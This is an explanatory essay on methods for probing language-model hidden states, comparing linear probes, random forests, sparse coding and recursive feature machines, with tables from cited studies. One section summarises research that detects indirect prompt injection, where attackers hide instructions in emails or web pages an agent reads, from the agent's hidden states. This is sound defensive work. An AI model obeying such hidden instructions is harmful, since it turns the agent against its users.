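Researchers who use control tasks treat a probe's power as a source of error. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued instead that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex it is. If they are right, a linear probe's simplicity is a disadvantage, and a researcher whose random forest scores higher should report the forest's score.

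### Probing as a measurement of information

Pimentel and colleagues define the aim of probing as finding out how much a hidden state $R$ reveals about a concept $T$. The standard quantity for this is the mutual information,

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the concept before anyone looks at the hidden state, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With equal numbers of singular and plural nouns, $H(T)$ is 1 bit.

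Computing the remaining uncertainty exactly would require the true probability of "plural" for every possible hidden state, which nobody has. But a probe's expected cross-entropy on new examples can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so every probe gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R)\ge H(T)-H_{\text{probe}}(T\mid R)$$

Suppose a forest has a cross-entropy of 0.55 bits on new nouns, a linear probe 0.40 and a small neural network 0.30. These results give lower bounds of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70 bits on the information the hidden states contain about grammatical number. The bounds don't conflict, and 0.70 is the closest to the true amount. A weak probe can only underestimate the information, so deliberately limiting the probe makes the measurement less accurate.

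Pimentel and colleagues argue that a probe can predict the concept only from information in the hidden state. They therefore see a false dichotomy between the hidden state encoding the concept and the probe merely learning it. They also object to penalising memorisation, since people who learn a language have to memorise its words.

Their own control keeps the labels but replaces each hidden state with a vector that depends only on the word. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) later showed that randomised controls on the labels and on the hidden states are equivalent in information-theoretic terms, so the two sides' methods are more similar than their disagreement suggests.

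### The text already contains the information

The definition has an awkward consequence. A model computes its hidden states from the text $S$, and by the data processing inequality this computation can't add information about the concept:

$$I(T;R)\le I(T;S)$$

If different sentences always produce different hidden states, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text from the hidden states, so the hidden states contain as much information about a concept as the text does. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two sentences produce the same hidden states, and Nikolaou and colleagues have since come close to proving it for models that read from left to right.

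A perfect probe would therefore score the same on a trained model, on a copy with random weights and on the text itself. Its score would measure how well English sentences determine grammatical number, which is a fact about English. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that, under their definition, searching for syntax in hidden states is "nonsensical".

Real probes are a long way from perfect, as their own experiment shows. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. For each estimate they trained 50 neural-network probes and kept the best. The table gives the uncertainty about a word's part of speech, in bits, for four of the eleven languages:

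| Language | Without any vector | With the fastText vector | With the BERT vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

BERT's vectors identify the word, so in theory they contain at least as much information as fastText's. Yet in six of the eleven languages, including Finnish and Turkish, the estimate for BERT was lower. The probes had not extracted everything from BERT's vectors, so the estimates depended partly on how easily a probe could learn from the available examples. Pimentel and colleagues give the same explanation. They end by asking researchers to define "ease of extraction" rigorously, but do not attempt a definition themselves.

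### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had proposed a suitable definition two months earlier, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is an intercepted coded message. It contains a lot of information, in the usual sense, about the opponent's plans, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it.

To measure usable information, a researcher first fixes a family $\mathcal V$ of prediction rules that the reader can apply. The usable information that $X$ provides about $Y$ is

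$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest average cross-entropy that any rule in the family can achieve with access to $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest without it. If the family includes every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If it includes only linear rules, it measures what a linear probe could read.

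Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. In the exclusive-or example, a linear rule can extract 0 bits about plurality from coordinates 17 and 905. If the next layer computes the exclusive-or and stores the result in a separate coordinate, a linear rule can extract 1 bit. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, this doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the computation only makes existing information easier to use.

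Under this definition, a linear probe's score is a reasonable estimate of the information that a linear function can extract, even though it is a poor estimate of the total information. A trained model and one with random weights also no longer have to score the same. But the definition doesn't specify which family of probes to use. For a middle layer, a family that resembles the next layer would be sensible, because the next layer takes the hidden state as its input.

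The definition fits forests less well than linear probes. It scores a family of probes by its best rule, even if training would not find that rule. A two-level tree solves the exclusive-or perfectly, so the score for forests on the 4,096 coordinates is the full bit. A forest trained in the usual way would almost never find that tree, and the estimate from its cross-entropy would be close to 0 bits. The gap between the defined and measured values is much smaller for linear probes, because standard training reliably finds the best weights for the training rows. With few rows, those weights may still do worse on new examples.

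### Accuracy against complexity

Later in 2020, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues proposed in *Pareto Probing* that researchers train many probes instead of choosing one, plot accuracy against complexity, and compare the resulting curves. A probe belongs on the curve if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. They agreed that the most accurate probe shows little about the model, but argued that the simplest probe is no better.

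They measured complexity in several ways. For linear probes, they used the rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions it reads, and the nuclear norm, a smoother measure that also counts how heavily the probe weights each direction. For comparing different kinds of probe, they shuffled the labels and measured how many of its own training examples a probe could still fit. (Control tasks measure accuracy on test examples instead.)

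Judging by simple probes alone gave absurd results. At every level of the nuclear norm, part-of-speech probes in Basque, Finnish and Turkish did better with fastText vectors, or with a separate arbitrary vector for each word, than with BERT's vectors. Simple probes rely mostly on the identity of the word, which is easy to read from those vectors. The arbitrary vectors also had an unfair advantage, because training adjusted them along with the probe while the complexity measure counted only the probe's weights.

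Part of the problem was that the task was too easy. Looking up each word's usual part of speech in the training data was already 86% accurate in English. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues therefore tried a harder task, finding the grammatical parent of every word in a sentence. They summarised each curve by the area under it, where higher is better. In English, BERT scored 0.57 and fastText 0.40. In Marathi, BERT scored slightly lower than fastText, at 0.25 against 0.27.

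The shuffled-label measure doesn't work well on the running example of 1,600 Llama hidden states, because a forest of fully grown trees and an unpenalised linear probe would both be at the far end of the complexity axis. To draw two useful curves, a researcher would have to vary the limit on the trees' leaves and the penalty on the linear probe's weights in steps.

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, also hold that the quality of a hidden state depends on both the accuracy and the complexity of the best classifier for it. Instead of training a classifier, they group the examples into clusters that flat boundaries can separate. For a task with 17 parts of speech, four of five models needed one cluster for each part of speech. The fifth, RoBERTa-large, needed 1,487 clusters, so Zhou and Srikumar conclude that a linear probe is not the best classifier for it. The number of clusters exaggerates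 the difference, though, because a linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of RoBERTa-large's training examples.

### Stored linearly, but not linearly accessible

Another argument against linear probes comes from superposition, where a model stores more features than it has coordinates. A linear probe may be unable to read these features, even if each has its own direction.

Suppose a model has only two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and uses them to store how positive, how formal and how technical a text is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It gives the three features directions 120 degrees apart:

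| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Positive | (1, 0) |
| Formal | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Technical | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The hidden state is the sum of the three directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular, so each feature affects the readings of the others. The hidden state still determines all three strengths if the features are sparse, meaning only a few are active at once. With at most two active features, every point in the plane corresponds to exactly one combination of strengths.

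Now take the concept "positivity is above 0.5" and three texts:

| Text | Hidden state | Positivity above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity 0.6, formality 1 | (0.1, 0.87) | yes |
| Positivity 0.6, technicality 1 | (0.1, −0.87) | yes |
| Positivity 0.1, nothing else | (0.1, 0) | no |

The hidden state of the last text is halfway between the other two. If a linear probe puts two points on the same side of its boundary, it also puts every point between them on that side, so no linear probe can label all three texts correctly. The rule $x+0.58|y|>0.5$ labels all three correctly, and a small neural network can easily represent it. The concept is therefore not linearly accessible, even though storage is linear here.

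A standard test can miss this failure. Suppose the dataset contains no texts that are both positive and technical. The linear rule $x+0.58y>0.5$ then classifies every text correctly, in both the training and test rows. On positive technical texts, the same rule holds only when positivity exceeds technicality by more than 0.5. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe finds only a quarter of the texts whose positivity is above 0.5, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%.

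### New combinations of features

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested linear probes by leaving certain combinations of features out of the training data. They simulated hidden states with between 50 and 10,000 features and compared linear probes with sparse coding. Given a list of the features' directions, sparse coding searches for a small set of features that add up to each hidden state.

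When given the true directions, sparse coding was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size, so the hidden states did contain the information. In practice, a researcher has to learn the directions from the hidden states. This worked well with up to 500 features, where sparse coding was 92% accurate on the new combinations, compared with 83% for linear probes. With many more features, the learned directions were poor and sparse coding was less accurate than the linear probes.

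Sparse autoencoders did no better than linear probes on the raw hidden states. In the abstract published in the conference proceedings, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoders' fixed encoder, which has to find the active features in a single step. In their updated version, they attribute it to the learned directions instead, because replacing the encoder with a full search didn't help when they kept the same directions.

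The advantage of sparse coding nearly disappeared on real models. These are average accuracies over eight text-classification datasets:

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the hidden state | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| Linear probe on autoencoder features | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Linear probe on sparse-coding features | 92.4% | 95.8% |

These tests did not hold out any combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that does. Their evidence that linear probes fail on new combinations therefore comes entirely from simulated data. The results on real models show only that any such failure has little effect on ordinary test sets.

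### How many features a linear probe can reach

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how much harder linear reading is in general. Suppose a model stores $m$ features along straight directions and at most $k$ of them are active in any text. The number of coordinates it needs depends on how someone will read them:

| Method of reading | Coordinates, up to a constant factor |
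|---|---|
| Any method | $k\log(m/k)$ is enough |
| Linear probes | at least $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$, and $k^2\log m$ is enough |

With both linear probes and nonlinear methods, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates, which supports the idea of superposition. But if $k$, the number of features active at once, doubles, a nonlinear method needs roughly twice as many coordinates, while linear probes need almost four times as many.

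The square comes from interference between features. Two random directions among Llama's 4,096 coordinates typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64. If a feature adds 1 to a probe's reading when present, and 100 other active features each add 1/64, the interference totals 1.56, more than the feature itself. With $d$ coordinates, interference from $k$ features can reach $k/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ has to grow with $k^2$ to keep it below a fixed limit. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound for yes-or-no features that a probe classifies with a threshold.

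Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the result with a million features, 100 of them active. They calculate that nonlinear methods need about 920 coordinates and linear probes about 20,000, so a typical hidden state of 4,096 coordinates would be large enough only for nonlinear methods. These figures come from setting the unknown constants in the formulas to 1. They show how fast the requirements grow, but not that a real model's hidden state falls between the two requirements.

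The bounds also require the probe to be right about every possible combination of active features. In a random combination, some features raise the reading and others lower it, so most of the interference cancels. With 100 active features in 4,096 coordinates, the standard deviation of the interference is about 0.16. A threshold halfway between 0 and 1 is more than three standard deviations from both, so a linear probe would be right about 99.9% of the time. This could explain why linear probes do so well on real models even if superposition is common. Their errors would occur mostly in texts where many interfering features appear together, and a test set may contain very few of these.

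Garg and colleagues also show that the direction a probe reads can differ from the direction in which the model stores the feature. In their example, a model stores "cat" and "happy" along overlapping directions. To keep "happy" from affecting its output, the "cat" probe needs weights perpendicular to the "happy" direction, which tilts them away from the "cat" direction. A researcher who added the probe's weights to a hidden state would therefore not be adding exactly what the model adds for "cat".

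### When a linear probe succeeds too easily

A linear probe can also succeed on a concept that the model doesn't store linearly. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) starts from the known result that if a network computes enough random nonlinear functions of its input, a weighted sum of their outputs can approximate almost any smooth function of that input.

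For example, plural nouns lie in the band between −0.67 and 0.67 on coordinate 812. If we add one unit that switches on above −0.67 and another that switches on above 0.67, the first minus the second is 1 inside the band and 0 outside it, so a linear probe can read the concept perfectly. A wide layer of random units will probably include some with thresholds close to these, even though nobody trained the layer to detect plural nouns.

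Kutluozen and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where networks received a scrambled version of two numbers. A linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly from a network with random weights and about 100 units. They propose three further measurements to distinguish such a network from one organised around the concepts.

1. The researcher reverses the probe and predicts the hidden state from the concepts. The result, reverse predictivity, is the share of the hidden states' variance that the concepts explain linearly.
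2. The researcher finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most, and checks how far the concepts account for variation along those directions.
3. The researcher trains the probe under one condition and tests it under another, such as a different drawing style.

In the simulation, the random networks' reverse predictivity levelled off at about 0.2. Two trained networks with 1,024 units both scored perfectly on the ordinary linear probe, but reverse predictivity was 0.99 for the one whose training penalised large weights and 0.78 for the other.

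Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3, an image model, on drawn scenes in which they knew the position of every person and animal. Scores for the positions were:

| Measurement | Trained DINOv3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Positions from hidden state, $R^2$ | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Hidden state from positions, $R^2$ | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Probe's correlation with positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
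| Probe's correlation with positions, new style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

$R^2$ is the share of variance that the predictions explain. The last two rows use a different summary of the image from the first two. Tuning the penalty on the probe's weights raised the random network's score from 0.33 to 0.66, so much of the accuracy in the ordinary test did not depend on training. Reverse predictivity separated the two networks more clearly. Training had organised part of DINOv3 around position, but most of the variation in its hidden states was unrelated to the positions. Among three sizes of DINOv3, the largest model had the most accurate probe and the lowest reverse predictivity.

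Reverse predictivity can be low even when a linear probe is accurate. In the earlier example where the average plural and singular hidden states were 4 apart, a linear probe could be 97.7% accurate, but grammatical number explains only 4 of the 4,100 units of total variance, or 0.1%. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore compare reverse predictivity with the maximum possible for those hidden states. For a single yes-or-no concept, the maximum is the share of variance along the direction with the most variance. Here that is 5 of the 4,100 units, so grammatical number reaches 80% of the maximum.

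Even this comparison can make an important concept look minor if other features vary more. Schiffman found that a single axis in Llama controlled subject-verb agreement, but such an axis need not account for much of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their first two measurements underrate features in superposition. They tested only image models, though they expect the measurements to work on language models too.

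### Whether transformers favour linear codes

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) defend linear probes by arguing that the design of transformers forces features into linear form. Attention multiplies the hidden state by a matrix when it moves information between tokens, and the final step, which turns a hidden state into scores for the next token, is also a matrix multiplication. They prove that if such a step can read a feature in every context, the relevant part of the hidden state lies in the same subspace in all contexts.

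The theorem assumes much of what it is meant to explain, because it covers only features that meet a definition of "communicable", and that definition requires that a linear step can read the feature. It therefore describes what follows when a feature is linearly accessible, but doesn't determine which features are linearly accessible.

Their experiment supports the weaker claim that a model with a nonlinear output step can encode information either in a form that a linear probe can read or in one that it can't. They trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, with remainders from 0 to 96, and replaced the usual linear output step with a small neural network. In some runs, the model answered about 95% of problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same hidden states was right on only about 20%. In other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear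 probe succeeded.

This also weakens the case for linear codes inside ordinary transformers, because their feed-forward layers can read information nonlinearly. Each neuron in those layers starts with a weighted sum, but several neurons together can decode a feature that no single weighted sum captures, as the network in BlueDot's puzzle did with its "country" feature. Saurez and colleagues name another exception, the calculation of attention weights, which is also nonlinear. Their argument is strongest for information that the model is about to output and weaker for the middle layers, where researchers do much of their probing.

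More direct evidence for linear codes comes from an experiment that used a model's own vectors for words such as "France" as probes, with no training, to classify phrases like "the country of the Eiffel Tower". With Llama 3 8B, this identified the right country out of five in 83% of cases. The objection that a powerful probe may learn the concept itself doesn't apply, because these probes weren't trained. The 83% figure is somewhat optimistic, however, because it is for the best of the model's many attention heads.

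### What these arguments imply for a forest

The information-theoretic argument supports using whichever probe, linear or nonlinear, has the lowest cross-entropy on new examples, so it supports a forest only when the forest has a lower cross-entropy than every other probe the researcher has tried. If the trees are fully grown, the researcher has to smooth the votes before calculating the cross-entropy, as with description length.

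Superposition is a better reason to use a nonlinear probe, but it gives little support for using a forest on raw coordinates. A forest would do well in the two-coordinate example because a modest number of splits can approximate the V-shaped boundary. In Llama, the same V would probably lie at an angle to all 4,096 coordinates, which is a problem for a forest but not for small neural networks or sparse coding.

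A forest is better suited to the output of sparse coding, where each feature has its own column. One split can test whether a feature is active, and two can test for a combination such as "positive and technical". Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained only linear classifiers on these columns, so their results don't show whether a forest would do better.

In terms of usable information, a forest's score measures what a forest can extract from the hidden states. No part of a transformer works like a forest, though, because a transformer's layers take weighted sums of coordinates. If a forest beats a linear probe on the same hidden states, those states contain information that the linear probe missed, but the next layer may or may not be able to use it.

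## What experiments comparing the probes found

Researchers rarely train a random forest and a linear probe on the same hidden states. In the clearest comparison on language models, the linear probe performed much better. In a larger comparison on DNA models, neither probe was consistently better.

### Word inflection in language models

Li and Subramani released the first version of *Model Internal Sleuthing* in June 2025. They tested 16 language models on English text and trained each probe to identify a word's inflection, such as plural noun or past-tense verb. The linear probe and a small neural network had accuracies between 0.9 and 1.0, while the random forest's was between 0.65 and 0.90.

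The neural network can also learn nonlinear rules, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the forests' errors. A likely cause is that inflection lies along directions that mix many coordinates, which trees detect poorly. The experiment's design may also have contributed, because each kind of inflection had its own forest, and forests for rare kinds, such as superlatives, had few positive examples to learn from.

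Random forests might have had more room to improve on linear probes in word identity, where the task is to recognise that "walk" and "walked" are forms of the same word, because linear probes do this well in early layers but worse in later ones. But forests needed too much computation for this task, so the comparison covers only inflection, which linear probes already predict almost perfectly.

The current version of Li and Subramani's paper covers 25 models and six languages, and no longer includes the random-forest probe. It compares a linear probe with a neural network that has one hidden layer of 64 units. For each layer of each model, Li and Subramani subtract the linear probe's selectivity from the neural network's. The average difference is negative for both tasks, so the linear probe is more selective on average.

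They take this as a sign that the neural network uses its extra capacity to learn spurious patterns instead of linguistic structure. For inflection, the two probes have similar accuracy on the real labels, so the difference must come mostly from their accuracy on the random labels. That shows only that the neural network could have memorised more words.

Selectivity on word identity is close to zero for both probes, which Li and Subramani attribute to surface correlations. The control task could also produce this result. It gives each word form a fixed random label, while the real task gives "walked" the label "walk" wherever it appears. A probe can do both tasks by recognising the word form, so there is little reason to expect a large gap in accuracy between the two tasks.

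### Fifty-seven DNA datasets

DNA models learn from long strings of the letters A, C, G and T, much as language models learn from text. In *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026) tested five of these models on 57 classification datasets. A typical task is to decide whether a stretch of DNA contains a promoter, a region where a cell starts reading a gene. For each sequence, the researchers averaged the model's final-layer hidden states over all positions.

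The baseline uses only counts of short strings of letters, called k-mers, and nothing from the models. Strings of six letters give $4^6=4096$ columns, each recording how often one string occurs. The probes' score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

Random forests are their main classifier, but they also trained linear probes to see whether the choice mattered:

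| Input | Linear probe better | Forest better | Mean MCC, linear minus forest | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTv3 | 25 | 14 | +0.009 | 0.094 |
| Caduceus | 40 | 12 | +0.023 | 0.002 |
| HyenaDNA | 10 | 37 | −0.036 | below 0.001 |
| DNABERT-2 | 4 | 43 | −0.041 | below 0.001 |
| Evo2 | 21 | 26 | −0.027 | 0.121 |
| Best k-mer counts | 24 | 21 | −0.004 | 0.908 |

The number of coordinates in a model's hidden states doesn't explain which probe does better. HyenaDNA and Caduceus both have hidden states with 256 coordinates, yet the random forest did better on one model and the linear probe did better on the other.

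One of the two reasons Civale and colleagues give for keeping the forest is that it doesn't systematically disadvantage any input. They argue that the choice of probe makes no significant difference for NTv3 or the k-mer counts, on which their main conclusions depend. But the forest does put Caduceus at a significant disadvantage. For NTv3, a p-value of 0.094 doesn't show that the probes are equally good. The average difference between the probes is 0.009, a third of NTv3's average lead of 0.027 over the best k-mer counts in the forest results.

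The other reason is that a forest doesn't assume a flat boundary can separate the classes. But a forest works best when individual columns are informative, which suits k-mer counts better than hidden states. Each k-mer column has its own meaning, such as the frequency of "TATAAA", while the coordinates of a hidden state may not, so the forest could favour the k-mer baseline.

A later check bears on this. It measured how far each model's hidden states were ahead of the 6-mer counts, or behind them, when both used the same kind of probe:

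| Mean MCC, model minus 6-mers | Forest | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTv3 | +0.061 | +0.096 | +0.069 |
| Caduceus | −0.006 | +0.012 | +0.003 |
| HyenaDNA | −0.052 | −0.009 | −0.016 |
| DNABERT-2 | −0.088 | −0.078 | −0.089 |
| Evo2 | −0.222 | −0.260 | −0.260 |

NTv3's lead is largest with the linear probe, so it is not an artefact of the forest. Civale and colleagues also see this as evidence against a forest-specific bias towards k-mer counts. But such a bias would make the models look worse with a forest than with a linear probe, and four of the five did look worse with a forest.

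The two experiments also seem to disagree about HyenaDNA. In the first, it scored 0.036 lower with the linear probe than with the forest, while the k-mer counts scored about the same with both. Switching to a linear probe should therefore leave HyenaDNA further behind the k-mer counts, but in the second experiment the switch nearly closed the gap.

The experiments used different pipelines. The first chose the best k-mer length for each dataset, while the second always used 6-mers, whose counts may suit a linear probe badly. Whatever the reason, details of the set-up can matter as much as the choice between a forest and a linear probe.

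Another result shows that a forest's score doesn't reliably measure how much information its input contains. Civale and colleagues trained forests on 6-mer counts alone, then on the same counts together with a model's hidden states. The second input contains everything in the first, so it can't be less informative. Yet adding Evo2's 1,920 coordinates made the forest worse on 48 of the 57 datasets and lowered the average MCC by 0.075. About a third of the columns available to draw at each split then came from Evo2, which left fewer chances to split on a useful 6-mer.

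### Boosted trees on autoencoder features

Trees should have a better chance on the output of a sparse autoencoder, where each column represents one feature. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by trying to tell AI-written text from human writing. Their input for each document was 65,536 numbers, one for each autoencoder feature across four layers of Gemma-2-2B. Each number was the feature's strongest activation in the document.

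They compared a logistic regression that had an L1 penalty with XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees. Unlike a random forest, boosting trains trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. They also ran both classifiers on about 930 hand-designed measures of grammar and style, such as the frequency of each punctuation mark. The AUROC scores were:

| Test set | Autoencoder features, logistic | Autoencoder features, trees | Style measures, logistic | Style measures, trees |
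|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 0.971 | 0.989 | 0.819 | 0.931 |
| COLING, development test | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.801 | 0.820 |
| COLING, final test | 0.942 | 0.929 | 0.777 | 0.815 |
| RAID | 0.952 | 0.963 | 0.775 | 0.835 |

With autoencoder features, the trees did better than the linear probes on text from the training sources but worse on two of the three other test sets. With the style measures, the trees did better on every test set. Dugan and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder features have mostly additive effects, while the style measures interact strongly.

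The first half of this conclusion is reasonable, but some of the trees' advantage on in-distribution text may come from using more features. The researchers chose the logistic regression's penalty partly to keep the number of features per document small enough for a person to read. They aimed for 30 to 100 active features with nonzero weight per document, and the classifier averaged just over 100. The trees had no such limit, and 150 trees with a maximum depth of six can make up to 9,450 splits.

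The scores alone don't show that interactions between measures explain the trees' advantage. Trees can also beat a linear rule when a single measure has a curved effect, for example if AI-written text has a middling number of commas and human writing has either few or many. Boosted trees that each split only once could distinguish the two explanations, because they can learn a curved effect for each measure but can't learn interactions between measures. If they did as well as the deeper trees, interactions would explain little of the advantage.

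These results are for boosted trees, and a random forest might behave differently. But they suggest that even when each column has a meaning, trees may do only slightly better than a linear probe, and that advantage may disappear on new kinds of text. The random forest in MICE did beat a logistic regression, but it had only 32 inputs.

### Detecting prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as emails or web pages. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether the latest material an agent had received contained such an attack, regardless of whether the agent obeyed it. They used eight models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters.

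Their data splits are stricter than most. They trained the probes on 8 combinations of task, attack and agent instructions, then tested them on 16 combinations in which the task, attack and instructions were all new. On this test, a linear probe on each model's best layer had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979.

Dong and colleagues also compared three kinds of probe at layers 4, 12, 18 and 24. The linear probe scored between 0.948 and 0.972, averaging 0.964. A neural network scored between 0.892 and 0.947. A residual network, which adds its input back to the output of its hidden layer, scored between 0.810 and 0.955. They conclude that extra nonlinear capacity doesn't help in this setting.

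All three probes used the same learning rate, batch size and ten passes through the training data. The settings that suit a linear probe may not suit a neural network, so the comparison may not be fair. The researchers had also varied the learning rate and batch size for linear probes on Qwen3-8B, and the average AUROC over three layers ranged from 0.919 to 0.970. A poor learning rate can therefore lower a probe's AUROC by about as much as the gap between the linear probe and the neural networks.

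Training for ten passes may also have hurt the neural networks. Even for the linear probe on the largest model, AUROC on the new combinations fell from 0.974 after one pass to 0.953 after ten, presumably because the probe was learning details of the training attacks. A more flexible probe can learn more of these details. The comparison is good evidence that a linear probe generalises well to new attacks with little tuning, but weaker evidence about how the models represent the attacks, because a neural network could lose on new attacks by overfitting to the old ones.

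Extra inputs didn't help here either. When the linear probe read three adjacent layers together instead of one, its average fell from 0.964 to 0.956.

### Recursive feature machines

Like a random forest, a recursive feature machine learns a nonlinear rule, but it also produces directions, as a linear probe does. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) used recursive feature machines in *Aggregate and conquer* to detect concepts such as hallucination and toxicity in language models.

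The method predicts the label of a new hidden state $x$ by comparing it with every training example $x_i$:

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x-x_i)^\top M\,(x-x_i)}\right)$$

Nearby examples count more than distant ones, and $L$ sets how quickly their influence fades. The matrix $M$ determines how much a difference along each direction counts towards the distance. Training repeats two steps:

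1. With $M$ fixed, the algorithm finds the weights $\alpha_i$ that best fit the labels. At the start, $M$ treats every direction equally.
2. It computes the gradient of $f$ at each training example, which is the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, and uses the gradients to update $M$:

$$M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

Directions that strongly affect the prediction then get more weight in the next round. After the last round, the leading eigenvectors of $M$, which are the directions it weights most heavily, serve as the concept's directions.

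This method can find a direction that a linear probe misses. Suppose again that plural nouns lie in a band partway along a direction that mixes all 4,096 coordinates. The prediction rises on one side of the band and falls on the other, so the gradients point in opposite directions and their average is close to zero. Multiplying each gradient by itself removes the sign, so the contributions from the two sides add up in $M$. With enough data, the leading eigenvector of $M$ should be that direction.

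Rotating the hidden states wouldn't affect the method, because distances stay the same and the gradients rotate with the data. This is its main advantage over a forest trained on raw coordinates. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* uses gradients in a similar way.

On Llama-3.1 8B, with each method using its best single layer, the F1 scores were:

| Task | Recursive feature machine | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
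|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions and answers | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.927 |
| HaluEval, general | 0.669 | 0.617 | 0.244 |
| FAVA | 0.614 | 0.603 | 0.235 |
| HaluEval-Wild | 0.674 | 0.651 | 0.658 |
| AgentHarm | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.564 |
| ToxicChat | 0.566 | 0.648 | 0.609 |
| TruthGen | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.872 |

The recursive feature machine did best on four tasks, and a linear method did best on three. Several of the gaps are small compared with the uncertainty, especially on HaluEval-Wild, where each test set had only 50 examples. Logistic regression's very low scores may have more to do with its threshold than its direction. On the general HaluEval task, logistic regression was 71% accurate, which is consistent with a threshold so high that it missed most hallucinations.

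Beaglehole and colleagues got most of their best results by combining layers. On the general HaluEval task, linear regression improved from 0.617 to 0.711 when a second linear regression combined its readings from every layer. Replacing linear regression with a recursive feature machine at a single layer gave a smaller improvement, to 0.669.

A more recent comparison favours linear probes. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, classified sentences from company reports and news articles by whether they concerned environmental, social or governance issues. They had 2,000 labelled sentences for each topic and used four models with between 8 and 31 billion parameters. The linear probe was more accurate for every model and topic:

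| Accuracy, range over four models | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.943–0.951 | 0.915–0.922 | 0.859–0.863 |
| First direction from the feature machine | 0.892–0.936 | 0.818–0.868 | 0.770–0.846 |
| Average over five directions | 0.844–0.940 | 0.768–0.834 | 0.802–0.840 |

Five-fold cross-validation gave the linear probe 1,600 training sentences in each round, while the feature machine had 1,000. The two methods also mostly used different prompts around the sentences. Hazenoot and colleagues tested the effect of both differences. The linear probe stayed ahead when both methods had the same training and test sentences. In a separate test on governance, where both also used the same prompts, the linear probe beat the feature machine's first direction in 20 of 21 cases and the average over its five directions in all 21.

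A larger difference is that the linear probe learned how much weight to give each layer, while the feature machine's scores were averaged equally over layers and converted to a label with a single threshold. This method discards the nonlinear rule $f$ and keeps only its directions. If a concept occupied a band of values along a direction, a single threshold would fail even if the feature machine had found exactly the right direction. The experiment shows that a linear probe makes better use of single directions, but it doesn't test whether the nonlinear rule itself would have been more accurate.

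### How to read a win, a loss and a tie

When a random forest outperforms a linear probe, it may have found a nonlinear pattern, or the concept may be linear but confined to a few coordinates, in which case an L1 penalty should help the linear probe. A badly chosen penalty or unscaled coordinates can also lower the linear probe's accuracy. If the forest still does better after the researcher fixes these problems, the next step is to find out what pattern it is using, for example by adding the squares of the most important coordinates to the linear probe's inputs.

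The linear probe scored higher than the random forest, so a weighted sum captures more of the concept than the forest did. This is only weak evidence that the model stores the concept linearly. A forest can't learn every rule that a linear probe can, at least from a realistic amount of data, so its failure to improve on the linear probe is little evidence about the rules that neither probe learned.

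Take the earlier example where Llama marks plural nouns by raising all 4,096 coordinates slightly, which puts the plural and singular averages 4 apart. Now suppose that a tenth of the singular nouns carry the same mark at double strength, which puts them 8 away from the other singular nouns. Plural nouns are then in the middle, and half of all nouns are plural. The best possible accuracies are roughly:

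| Rule | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forest that checks 500 coordinates | 72% |
| One threshold on the sum of all coordinates | 93% |
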